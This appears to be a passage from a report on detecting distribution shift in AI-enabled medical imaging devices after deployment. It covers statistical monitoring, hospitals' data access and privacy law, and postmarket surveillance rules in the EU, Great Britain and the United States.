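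*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) tested such a monitor on census data, using models trained in California to predict people's income and travel time. A change in the inputs triggered labelling, but only the labels could raise an alarm. This separation matters because inputs from two other places differed from California's by similar amounts, yet the income model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in the District of Columbia and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

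When a harmful change did affect the inputs, strategies that relied on labels alone took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to detect it. The difference was greatest when the budget allowed labels for only 0.2% of cases. However, harmless changes also led to many label requests. In the District of Columbia, the monitor requested more than 99% of all labels because the budget applied only while the inputs looked like California's. A manufacturer would need a separate limit on labeling after an alarm.

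False alarms also use up labels. A weekly test at the 5% level gives 2.6 false alarms a year at each clinic. If each one leads to a check of 1,820 cases, the clinic uses about 4,700 labels a year on false alarms. With a CUSUM chart that gives one false alarm every 168 weeks, it uses about 560 a year.

A missed alarm costs patients. Suppose a device screens 1,000 patients a week, 50 of them ill, and a new camera lowers its sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.75, so that it misses five more ill patients every week. If an input test raises an alarm immediately, the manufacturer can collect 1,820 cases in two weeks, during which the device misses about 10 additional patients. If the test misses the change and experts label only 10 random cases a week, collecting 1,820 takes 182 weeks, and the device misses about 910. With a single input test that detects the change 79% of the time, the average is

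0.79 × 10 + 0.21 × 910 = 199

additional missed patients, nearly all of them from the missed alarms. Increasing the random sample to 35 cases a week would reduce the average to about 63.

The random sample is also needed to detect concept drift, which Cao simulated by changing only the outcomes. On the travel-time task with the smallest budget, the input-triggered monitor never detected the change in 500 runs of 200,000 cases each. A version that reserved half its budget for labelling cases regardless of their inputs missed the change in 49 runs.

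*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that when a device reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, radiologists could report a random sample of the X-rays it has cleared. If they find no missed abnormalities in 300, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the X-rays the device clears contain one. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 X-rays with no missed abnormalities.

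## Who can get access to the deployment data

Koch and colleagues expect target labels to be missing, but they argue that "access to unlabelled target data should be available", while acknowledging that availability may depend on the device's application and deployment route. The route matters because a manufacturer whose software runs on a hospital's own server may never receive an image from that hospital.

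### From the scanner to the device

After a chest CT scan, the scanner sends the images to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS). A routing program reads the description in the scan's header. If the description matches a rule, such as "pulmonary embolism study", the program forwards a copy to the AI device, which sends its answer to the PACS or the radiologist's worklist.

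If the device runs on a hospital server, the scan, the copy it analyses and its output all stay on the hospital's network. The manufacturer may receive error logs and usage counts, but it gets images or scores only if the hospital agrees to send them. If the device runs in the manufacturer's cloud, a gateway program in the hospital typically removes the patient's name and uploads the copy. The manufacturer has the image at least during the analysis, but the contract determines whether it may keep the image or use it for monitoring. Hospitals can also buy several tools through a platform run by another company, which may hold the copies and set its own deletion date. In the British chest X-ray project by Luis and colleagues, the researchers lost one of their two sites because copies were kept for only 30 days.

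To reconstruct what the device received, a hospital needs its routing records as well as its image archive. Even a complete archive includes scans that the router never forwarded to the device, and it may have compressed the images since the device analysed them.

The 2024 retinal study avoided most of these problems. Its photographs came from many clinics, but a single company, EyePACS, already held them all. They were also anonymised, so the researchers did not need the patients' consent. In contrast, a manufacturer that sells to a hundred hospitals may have to negotiate with each one.

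### Privacy law and contracts

Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, a manufacturer that processes identifiable images for a hospital is the hospital's "business associate" and may use them only as the law and its agreement with the hospital allow. But HIPAA's privacy rule also lets a hospital disclose patient information, without the patient's authorisation, to the company responsible for an FDA-regulated product so that the company can conduct postmarket surveillance. The hospital must disclose only the minimum necessary for that purpose. The rule permits this disclosure but doesn't require it, so a cautious hospital can still refuse.

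In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category that nobody may process without a specific justification. The hospital is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and a manufacturer that runs its device in the cloud is the "processor", which follows the hospital's instructions. If the manufacturer also uses the images to meet its own surveillance duty, it probably becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own justification. The GDPR allows processing necessary to ensure high standards of quality and safety in medical devices, if it is based on EU or national law with suitable safeguards. Lawyers can disagree about whether the general duty to monitor a device is specific enough to meet that condition.

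The GDPR still applies to patient data after names are replaced with codes, as long as the hospital keeps the key. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient that has no realistic means of identifying the people. This should make coded output scores easier to send to a manufacturer than images, which are harder to make anonymous.

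The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation adopted in 2025, is due to open another route in 2029. Companies will be able to apply to a national body for access to health data to test algorithms, including those in medical devices. They will have to work in a secure computing environment and may take out only anonymous results. Since each project needs a permit, this route would suit a yearly check better than a weekly one.

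Neither legal system forbids monitoring, but neither gives the manufacturer a general right to a hospital's images. The manufacturer has to secure access in the sales contract, or it will depend on the hospital's goodwill after the sale. The contract should cover at least the right to use images and scores for surveillance, how long the manufacturer may keep them, and whether it may ask for reports and diagnoses later.

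Partial access can also bias the results. Suppose 100 hospitals of equal size use a device, and 60 of them share their data. If the device is right 90% of the time at those 60 and 80% of the time at the other 40, its overall accuracy is 86%, but the manufacturer will measure 90%. Hospitals with old equipment and few technical staff may be the least able to share data and the most likely to have data that differs from P.

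### De-identification, storage and missing outcomes

HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify data. An expert can certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or the hospital can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier. These include every part of a date except the year, and without full dates it can be impossible to tell whether an image was taken before or after a camera was replaced. A third option, the "limited data set", keeps dates but removes names and other direct identifiers. A hospital may share it for public health and certain other purposes if the recipient signs a data use agreement. This option often suits monitoring better, and the American College of Radiology's registry also keeps scan dates.

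Removing the patient's details from the image file's header may not be enough. Some ultrasound machines write the patient's name into the picture itself, and software can reconstruct a recognisable face from a CT scan of the head. If the hospital blurs or crops the images to hide the name or face, the manufacturer would have to process the reference set in the same way, or the shift test might detect the blurring or cropping.

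Storage is a fairly small obstacle. A CT scan with 500 slices of 512 × 512 pixels, at two bytes per pixel, takes up about 262 megabytes. The 40,490 scans that the Atlanta health system's pulmonary embolism device processed in two years would therefore need about 10.6 terabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost about $210 a month. Security, backups and staff time would add to this, but a monitoring programme that already pays specialists to label images could probably afford the total. Output scores would cost even less to store, since five scores take up only 20 bytes.

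Linking an image to the patient's later diagnosis is difficult. The image is in the picture archive, the radiologist's report may be in a radiology information system, and the biopsy result may be in the laboratory's system. A death may appear only in another hospital's records. If a hospital matches 95% of cases at each of three linking steps, about 86% remain, and the missing patients may differ from the rest.

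After de-identification, a manufacturer that receives an image in March may be unable to tell which biopsy result in April belongs to the same case. Hospitals usually solve this by giving each case a random code and keeping the key, so they can look up the outcomes and send them under the same code. The manufacturer then depends on the hospital to keep doing this work.

### Monitoring with less than the full images

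A manufacturer that can't obtain images can still use some of the monitoring methods:

| What leaves the hospital | What the manufacturer can run | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Images | All the input-based tests, including C2ST and MMDD | Hardest to obtain |
| Internal features of the device's network | C2ST or a kernel test on the features | Changes that the network doesn't represent are invisible |
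| Output scores for each case | MUKS, black box shift estimation, confidence-based estimation | Changes that leave the scores the same are invisible |
| Summary statistics | Control charts, black box shift estimation, a coarser version of MUKS | Nobody at the manufacturer can examine the cases behind an alarm |
| Only the result of a test run on site | Any method the hospital can run | The hospital needs software, computing power and usually reference data |

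Of the three tests in the retinal experiment, MUKS is the easiest to run when a hospital will not release images, though it was less sensitive than C2ST.

Sharing a model's internal features is a compromise between sharing the images and sharing only the model's outputs. A ResNet-50 reduces each image to 2,048 numbers just before its last layer. These take up about 8 kilobytes, compared with 786 kilobytes for an uncompressed colour photograph of 512 × 512 pixels. In the chest X-ray experiment by Badea and colleagues, a test on such features detected far more alterations than a test on the outputs. But the features contain more information about the patient than the five output scores do, so a hospital shouldn't assume that they are anonymous.

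Some tests need even less than one score per case. Black box shift estimation needs only how many times the device gave each answer, and a control chart needs only a weekly count of flagged patients and the total screened. For MUKS, the hospital can report how many cases scored at or below each of several cut-offs, but the test loses sensitivity if there are few cut-offs. In the earlier example with six photographs from each source, the largest gap between the retinopathy scores was 5/6, with a p-value of 0.026. If the hospital reports counts only at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the largest visible gap falls to 4/6 and the p-value rises to 0.14. Cut-offs at every 0.05 would recover the full gap.

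Summary statistics are also enough for C2ST once its domain classifier has been trained. The hospital runs the classifier on m new photographs and sends the average logit and the standard deviation, s_Q. The manufacturer does the same for m photographs from the reference set and calculates

z = (average logit in P − average logit in Q)/√(s_P²/m + s_Q²/m)

With 100 photographs on each side, average logits of 0.8 and −0.4, and standard deviations of 2, z is 1.2/0.28, or 4.2. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 raises an alarm at the 5% level. This z-test replaces the permutation test, which needs the individual logits. The formula assumes independent photographs, so the hospital should use only one per patient.

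A kernel test can work in the same way if the kernel has the form k(x, y) = φ(x) · φ(y), where φ turns an image into a list of numbers and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. MMD² is then the squared distance between the average list in P and the average list in Q. The hospital sends one averaged list, and the manufacturer doesn't need to compare individual images.

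Summary data can still raise privacy concerns. An average over three patients with a rare disease may reveal something about each of them, so hospitals often withhold small counts. This makes it harder to check how the device performs in small groups.

### Sending the test to the hospital

Training C2ST is harder than running it, because the domain classifier has to learn from both P and Q. The manufacturer could send its reference images to the hospital, if the patients' consent and the licences allow it. Otherwise the two sides can train the classifier together without exchanging images. The error that training tries to minimise is a sum of two parts:

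L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), P) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(yⱼ), Q)

Here ℓ measures how wrong the classifier f is about one image. The first part uses only the manufacturer's images, x, and the second uses only the hospital's, y. Each side can therefore calculate how its own part would change the classifier's parameters, and adding the two changes gives the same training step as pooling the images.

This is a form of federated learning, in which several sites train one network without pooling their data. Sites often train their own copies for many steps before averaging them, to reduce communication. That works badly here because the manufacturer's copy would learn to answer "P" for every image and the hospital's copy would learn to answer "Q", so the two sides would have to communicate after every step or every few steps. The changes each side proposes to the network can also reveal information about its training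 images. With many hospitals, a secure protocol can hide each one's contribution in the total, but with only two parties the manufacturer can subtract its own contribution and recover the hospital's.

Other monitors are easier to install on site. A trained autoencoder, D3M and the Stanford haemorrhage monitor can run without the manufacturer's reference images, and CheXstray uses the hospital's own earlier X-rays as its reference set.

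On-site tests also leave the hospital in control of the raw data after an alarm. If the manufacturer knows only that an alarm occurred, it can't tell whether the cause was a new camera or a filing error. The contract should therefore specify who investigates alarms and whether the hospital will release a few example images after one.

### Keeping a usable reference set

Comparing deployment data with P also requires the manufacturer to keep its own data. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep a device's technical documentation for at least ten years after the last unit goes on the market. It doesn't expressly require them to keep every validation image, and a two-sample test can't be run on a summary figure such as a sensitivity of 97.5%.

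The manufacturer also has to keep the original reference images, not just their output scores. If it updates the device, the new version will give the same images different scores, and MUKS could wrongly flag the update as a shift unless the manufacturer reruns the reference images through the new version. The manufacturer also needs patient codes, to keep images of the same patient together, and the original task labels, in case a definition changes. Its right to use the images has to last as long as the device is in use.

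Missing patient details reduce the reference set further. In the EyePACS collection, only 77% of the photographs came with the patient's ethnicity. A manufacturer can run C2ST without ethnicity data, but needs it to find out whether a change in the ethnic mix of patients caused an alarm.

A hospital usually has none of this material, and its own earlier images can't replace a sample from P. A public image collection is a poor substitute, because a test might detect differences between the collection and the hospital's images that are unrelated to the device's validation.

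A good description of the validation patients would help a little. Suppose the manufacturer states that 30% of its 2,000 validation patients were over 60, and a hospital finds that 42% of its first 500 patients are. The difference is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. This check takes almost no effort, but it covers only the attributes the manufacturer chose to list.

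Manufacturers could also give hospitals the device's scores for its test images without releasing the images. In the retinal study, five scores for each of the 26,150 test photographs would take up about half a megabyte. With that file and the device's scores for its own patients, a hospital could run MUKS itself.

An outside auditor would have to obtain data from both the manufacturer and the hospital. Koch and colleagues add that auditors may find the tests harder to run because the tests require product-specific technical knowledge. A manufacturer has that knowledge, but its legal responsibility for surveillance doesn't by itself give it access to a hospital's archive.

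### What hospitals and device makers told the FDA

In 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Its request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, covered practical barriers, patient privacy and data protection, as well as methods of detecting changes in inputs and outputs. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that the agency received more than 100 comments.

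The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, wants vendors to be responsible for the tools they sell. Its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that the "black box" nature of many AI systems makes it harder for hospitals to find flaws in them. It says that some hospitals, particularly rural, critical access and other safety-net hospitals, may lack the staff or resources for continuing measurement, and that many of them have not deployed AI tools. Critical access hospitals are small, mostly rural hospitals with a special Medicare payment status, and safety-net hospitals treat many poor or uninsured patients. The association asks for training, technical assistance and possible grants to help them.

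It also suggests adding a field to the FDA's adverse event reports for a shift between the training data and the population served. A hospital could fill in this field only if it knew what the training data contained. The association did not explain how vendors would get the deployment data they need for monitoring. A hospital that wants the vendor to monitor the device has to give the vendor at least some scores or statistics, or run the vendor's test itself. A small hospital without technical staff might find it easiest to use a cloud device whose contract already allows monitoring.

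Device makers focused instead on whether the FDA should add new requirements. AdvaMed, a trade association of medical technology companies, opposed a separate framework for AI. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, it wanted the agency to rely on the quality management systems that manufacturers must already have. MedTech Dive reports similar views from the manufacturer Olympus but quotes no company asking for access to hospital data.

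In October 2025, AdvaMed recommended improved data privacy policies to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (AdvaMed, 2025). In a later letter to the federal office for health information technology, it named data privacy among the barriers that slow the adoption of AI devices. Both submissions concerned AI in healthcare generally, so they are only indirect evidence that manufacturers have trouble getting monitoring data.

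Locking a model does not protect it from distribution shift, but the Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models may carry lower risk and not require postmarket monitoring. If regulators accepted this, manufacturers of devices with locked models would have little reason to negotiate for deployment data.

In its comment *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* (AMIA, 2025), the American Medical Informatics Association supports data sharing between institutions, common data standards and aggregated performance reports. Aggregated reports could show a national trend without any images being released, but the average might hide a fall in performance at one small hospital. The National Health Council, a patient advocacy organisation, wants the FDA to require manufacturers to de-identify data, store them securely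 and control who can use them.

### The FDA's contract with ECRI

The FDA has since hired ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety and evaluates medical technology, to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December 2026, but its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had already described the work at a conference in Las Vegas on 18 November. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), he said that ECRI was looking for American hospitals to help it develop an evaluation framework to measure how devices perform over time where clinicians use them.

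Yesil (2026) reports secondhand, in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, that participating hospitals will form a Clinical AI Advisory Group, which ECRI will recruit until March 2027. Yesil also reports that the project will analyse more than 12 months of post-deployment data and publish interactive dashboards and independent evaluation reports. If collection starts only after recruitment ends, a full year of data will not exist before spring 2028. The project could produce results sooner if hospitals contribute data they already have.

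Yesil says the project will be a nationwide, real-time surveillance system. Schabacker describes it more modestly, and he is the better source because he heads the organisation doing the work. The volunteer hospitals may also not be representative of the country. Those that the American Hospital Association describes as short of staff are probably the least likely to join, and many of them have no AI devices to monitor.

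Schabacker did not disclose the contract's value, a timetable or the names of any hospitals. Neither Health Data Management nor Yesil reports which devices ECRI will follow, whether hospitals will send images, scores or only statistics, or where the correct diagnoses will come from. They also don't report whether manufacturers will supply reference data. Without such data, ECRI could compare hospitals with one another and follow each one over time, but it could not test whether their patients differ from those on whom the device was validated.

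ECRI also collects reports of problems with AI devices through its existing reporting network. This requires no access to a hospital's archive, but it depends on staff noticing the problem. According to ECRI's *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub*, 7% of attendees at one of its webcasts knew of incidents at their own facility in which AI could have contributed to actual or potential harm. A missed case of retinopathy is unlikely to be reported, because the patient goes home with a normal result.

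## What regulators require manufacturers to monitor

Much of the law on medical devices, like ECRI's reporting network, depends on somebody noticing a problem. In the European Union, Great Britain and the United States, manufacturers must collect information about their devices in use and tell the regulator about serious harm. But none of the three has a general surveillance rule in force that mentions distribution shift or requires manufacturers to compare P with Q.

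How much monitoring a manufacturer has to do depends partly on the device's risk class. The EU has four main classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III, and software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or higher. The United States has three, and most AI devices are in the middle one.

| | EU device regulation | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
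| Data to collect | Data on quality, performance and safety, throughout the device's lifetime | Similar data, under a written surveillance plan | Complaints and other feedback, plus study data if the FDA orders a study |
| Regular report | Yearly for classes IIb and III, at least every two years for IIa, when necessary for I | Yearly for classes IIb and III, every two years for IIa, every three for I | None for most AI devices |
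| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and public health threats | Within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and public health threats | Within 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
| Distribution shift named | No | No | Only in a draft and in requests for comment |

### The EU's Medical Device Regulation

The main EU law is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (European Parliament and Council, 2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. Article 83 requires the manufacturer of every device to run a surveillance system that "actively and systematically" gathers data on the device's quality, performance and safety. The manufacturer must use the data to update its assessment of benefits and risks, its clinical evaluation and its instructions for use. Fimea, the Finnish regulator, explains in *System and plan* that manufacturers must look for information themselves as well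 as collect incident reports and customer feedback.

Article 84 requires a written surveillance plan, and an annex requires the plan to include suitable indicators and threshold values for reassessing benefits and risks. These thresholds are the regulation's closest equivalent to τ, the largest drop in performance that a manufacturer will tolerate. But the manufacturer chooses the indicator. Sensitivity on a quarterly sample of labelled photographs would qualify, and so might complaints per thousand scans, which are much less likely to reveal a shift.

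Under Article 85, manufacturers of class I devices summarise their surveillance results in a report that regulators can request. Under Article 86, manufacturers of higher-class devices write a periodic safety update report, which must also estimate the size and "other characteristics" of the population using the device. For a retinopathy tool, comparing this estimate with the validation patients could reveal a subgroup shift, but the regulation doesn't require manufacturers to make the comparison.

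For class III and implantable devices, the manufacturer submits the report to its notified body, the organisation that certifies the device, and the notified body must review it. For other devices, the manufacturer only has to make the report available. A shift that begins the day after a report could continue for a year before the next one is due, or for two years in a class IIa device.

Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines. The regulation counts a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident, and an incident is serious if it led or might lead, even indirectly, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. The manufacturer has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly become seriously worse, and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. An alarm from C2ST is probably not an incident, since it shows only that the photographs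 have changed, but a confirmed fall in sensitivity for proliferative retinopathy probably is. A manufacturer that isn't sure whether an incident is reportable must still report it.

Article 88 adds trend reporting for non-serious incidents and expected side effects. The manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in their frequency or severity if it could change the balance of benefits and risks, and must set out the statistical method in advance. The EU's parallel regulation for laboratory tests also requires manufacturers to report a significant increase in expected erroneous results compared with the stated performance. This rule would suit diagnostic AI, but it covers software that analyses blood or tissue samples, not software that reads retinal photographs or CT scans.

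The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national regulators and the European Commission write joint guidance, published a general guide to postmarket surveillance in December 2025. The group's guides explain how regulators understand manufacturers' surveillance duties but are not legally binding.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act, a separate 2024 EU law, will add a second set of monitoring duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include most AI devices that a notified body has to assess. Under Article 72, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, the provider (here the manufacturer) must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy. A manufacturer that collected only complaints would find it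 hard to show that its system was still accurate enough. Like the device regulation, Article 72 doesn't name distribution shift, but it is more explicit about continuing performance.

The EU AI Act also partly addresses manufacturers' access to data. Under the Act, monitoring data "may be provided by deployers", which include hospitals. Another article requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions, inform the provider where relevant, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These provisions don't give the manufacturer a right to the hospital's images. But MUKS would need only a log of the device's output scores, so a manufacturer could design its logs to support monitoring.

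The EU amended the Act before these duties took effect for medical devices. The Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. It sets these dates:

| Date | What is due |
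|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as the device regulation |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission rules on where a product law's equivalent protection allows some AI Act duties to be limited |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements start to apply to medical devices |
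| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Article 72 has applied since August 2026, but only to high-risk systems. The provisions that classify medical devices as high-risk don't apply until August 2028, so in practice the duty for device manufacturers starts then.

The amendments moved machinery out of the Act's main regime but left medical devices in it. MedTech Europe, the industry's European trade association, notes in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) that devices will remain subject to parallel requirements under both laws. The duplication may be smaller in practice because manufacturers can choose to integrate the AI monitoring into their existing device surveillance (activeMind.legal, *Article 72*). The limits due in August 2027 can apply only to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so they cannot remove Article 72, but they could weaken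 it by limiting the accuracy requirement against which manufacturers must judge their data.

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026, with a list of everything a plan must include. The Commission could have used that list to make shift detection compulsory. The amended Act requires only guidance and a voluntary template, on the ground that this gives providers more flexibility.

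Many devices may never come under Article 72. A system already on the market before August 2028 stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the manufacturer can keep selling new units of the same model. A locked retinopathy tool first sold in July 2028 could be sold to hundreds of new clinics without any AI Act monitoring, even though each new clinic could introduce distribution shift. The 2030 deadline for public authorities limits this exemption, but the amending law doesn't state whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

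One amendment, the new Article 4a, could immediately help with subgroups. It lets providers and deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Among other strict conditions, no other party may receive the data. A hospital could rely on the article to compare the device's accuracy between ethnic groups, but not to send patients' ethnicities to the manufacturer.

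### The proposed revision of the device regulation

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device regulation, and the proposal was still pending at the start of December 2026. The European Parliament's health committee had approved a version that largely kept the Commission's text, as reported in RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, also has to agree before the regulation can change.

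The Commission's proposal would reduce some routine reporting. MedTech Europe (2026) says it includes risk-based updates to the periodic safety reports and replaces full recertification with periodic reviews of certificates. In *Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for more frequent updates than the Commission proposed. For detecting distribution shift, the content of the reports probably matters more than their frequency. A yearly report based on complaints would miss most shifts, while a report every two years based on labelled samples would at least detect the large ones.

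Another part of the Commission's proposal would affect AI more, by moving medical devices to the section of the AI Act's annex that now includes machinery. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in that section, and Article 72 is not one of them. If the move became law before August 2028, the Act's monitoring duty might never apply to medical devices. The Commission could write similar requirements into the device rules, but manufacturers can't yet know whether these would include monitoring.

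### Great Britain

Great Britain's surveillance rules took effect on 16 June 2025, as an amendment to the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. They closely follow the EU's rules, requiring a surveillance plan, regular reports and trend reports, and setting the same deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They also apply to devices that entered the British market with an EU certificate. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

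Class I, the lowest class, has the longest reporting interval. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* explains that a manufacturer must write its first surveillance report within three years of the device reaching the market, or of the new rules taking effect if the device was already on sale, and update it at least every three years. This matters for AI because Britain still classifies devices under older rules, which leave some software in class I that the EU now places in class IIa or higher. The same tool could therefore need a report every two years in France and every three in England.

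The UK government has said that it intends to move many AI products into higher classes. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) confirms that it also plans new pre-market regulations. The memorandum adds that Britain recognises EU-certified devices until June 2030, and that a consultation on making this recognition indefinite opened in February 2026. If recognition becomes indefinite, EU decisions about AI devices will continue to determine much of what British hospitals can buy, but British surveillance duties will still apply.

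Britain has no surveillance rule specific to AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices, set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. In a call for evidence that closed in February 2026, the commission asked how to spot problems after a device is in use and how to divide responsibility between companies, hospitals and staff. The MHRA has also tested monitoring in its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test new products with regulators. One of the first projects was FAMOS, the service that drew control charts for two chest X-ray tools in the National Health Service. These projects may shape future rules, but they don't oblige manufacturers to monitor for shift.

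### The United States: complaints, event reports and ordered studies

American postmarket surveillance law relies more on people reporting problems. Manufacturers must have a system for handling complaints, including any claim that a device performs poorly. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which also requires manufacturers to gather feedback after production. Manufacturers could use tests for distribution shift to meet that requirement, but the standard doesn't specify them.

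A manufacturer has 30 days to report to the FDA after learning of information that reasonably suggests its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but can choose whether to report malfunctions. Doctors' offices don't have to report any of these events. This is a significant gap for retinopathy screening, because a main purpose of the software is to let primary care offices screen patients without an eye specialist.

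Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to carry out a surveillance study of certain class II and III devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and must normally start surveillance within 15 months of the order. The FDA can usually require up to three years of surveillance. Such a study could measure a device's accuracy against proper labels, but it covers one device for a limited time and starts only after the FDA has a reason to order it.

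The FDA can make a study a condition of approval for high-risk devices. Most AI devices reach the market by a simpler route, showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA can also set conditions when it authorises a new type of device. In January 2024 it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps doctors assess skin lesions for cancer, and required the manufacturer to test it further in patients representative of the US population, including groups with few melanomas in the original studies. This requirement is close to a check for subgroup shift, but it applies only to DermaSensor.

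### What the FDA has asked about and drafted

The FDA has discussed distribution shift more directly in documents that create no duties. In a September 2025 request for comment, it described how changes in patients, clinical practice, data inputs and infrastructure can reduce a device's performance. It also acknowledged that manufacturers evaluate many AI devices mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as clinical conditions change. The agency asked which data companies use for monitoring, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they define a decline in performance. It stated that the request was neither draft nor final guidance and did not propose policy changes.

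The request uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as synonyms. A future rule would need to distinguish them, because if the FDA told manufacturers only to "monitor for drift", a company could comply by testing its inputs every week and never detect pure concept drift.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as software that drafts radiology reports. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it, on topics including risk assessment, evaluation before sale, postmarket monitoring and AI systems that act on their own. The FDA invited comments until 19 October and described the discussion paper as a step towards a new regulatory approach (FDA, 2026).

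According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. The argument for this is that tests before sale can cover only a small share of what a generative device might be asked to do. But if hospitals withhold data, or if radiologists' edited drafts serve as the labels, the manufacturer might learn less from monitoring than a conventional trial would have shown before sale.

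The FDA may also lack the power to enforce such an exchange. Its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, leaves open whether the approaches fit within the agency's existing legal authority. Ordering a separate study of each device under section 522 would be a cumbersome way to monitor hundreds of products, so Congress might have to pass a new law to create a general duty to monitor.

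The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole lifecycle recommends that manufacturers monitor changes in performance, as well as changes in inputs and in how clinics use the device that could affect performance. It suggests that they describe their monitoring plan when they apply to sell the device. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finalising this guidance a top priority for its 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. The list of priorities also includes a draft on generative AI. Even final FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, but many follow it because it shows what reviewers expect.

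### Why event reports miss a gradual decline

An event report usually starts when someone notices a single wrong result. If a screening tool misses disease in an eye and a doctor finds it a year later, the doctor may assume it developed in the meantime and may not know that software graded the earlier photograph.

Noticing a single error isn't enough to identify a malfunction, which US rules define as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A tool with a sensitivity of 85% will miss 15 of every 100 diseased eyes even when it works exactly as the manufacturer stated. Someone who sees one missed case can't tell whether the tool's sensitivity has fallen, because that requires knowing the rate of missed cases.

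In principle, the manufacturer could calculate a rate from the reports it receives. In the earlier example of a clinic that screens 1,000 patients a week, a new camera lowered the device's sensitivity from 85% to 75%. With 50 ill patients a week, the device misses 650 a year instead of 390. If one miss in a hundred leads to a report, the manufacturer can expect 3.9 reports in a normal year and 6.5 in a year with the new camera.

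Report counts vary by chance, so the manufacturer would have to wait for eight reports in a year to keep the false alarm rate below 5%. After the fall in sensitivity, it would have only a 33% chance of receiving eight or more. Labelling 1,820 random cases, which the clinic produces in two weeks, would detect the same fall about 80% of the time.

Pooling reports from many clinics helps only if the shift affects most of them. Suppose ten such clinics use the device and one buys the new camera. The expected number of reports rises from 39 to about 42, and the detection rate falls to about 9%. The manufacturer would have to analyse each clinic separately, with very few reports from each.

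False positives are easier to notice than missed disease because every patient the device refers sees a specialist, and a clinic soon notices if its referrals double. Complaints are therefore more likely to reveal a shift that makes a device too cautious than one that makes it miss disease, although the second is usually more dangerous. Hospitals also notice sudden failures, and will call the manufacturer the same day if a software update makes a device reject every scan.

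### Recalls and event reports

The largest study of recalls, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2025), fits this pattern but can't prove it. It covered 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled a total of 182 times. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these recalls, and about 43% of all recalls came within a year of authorisation.

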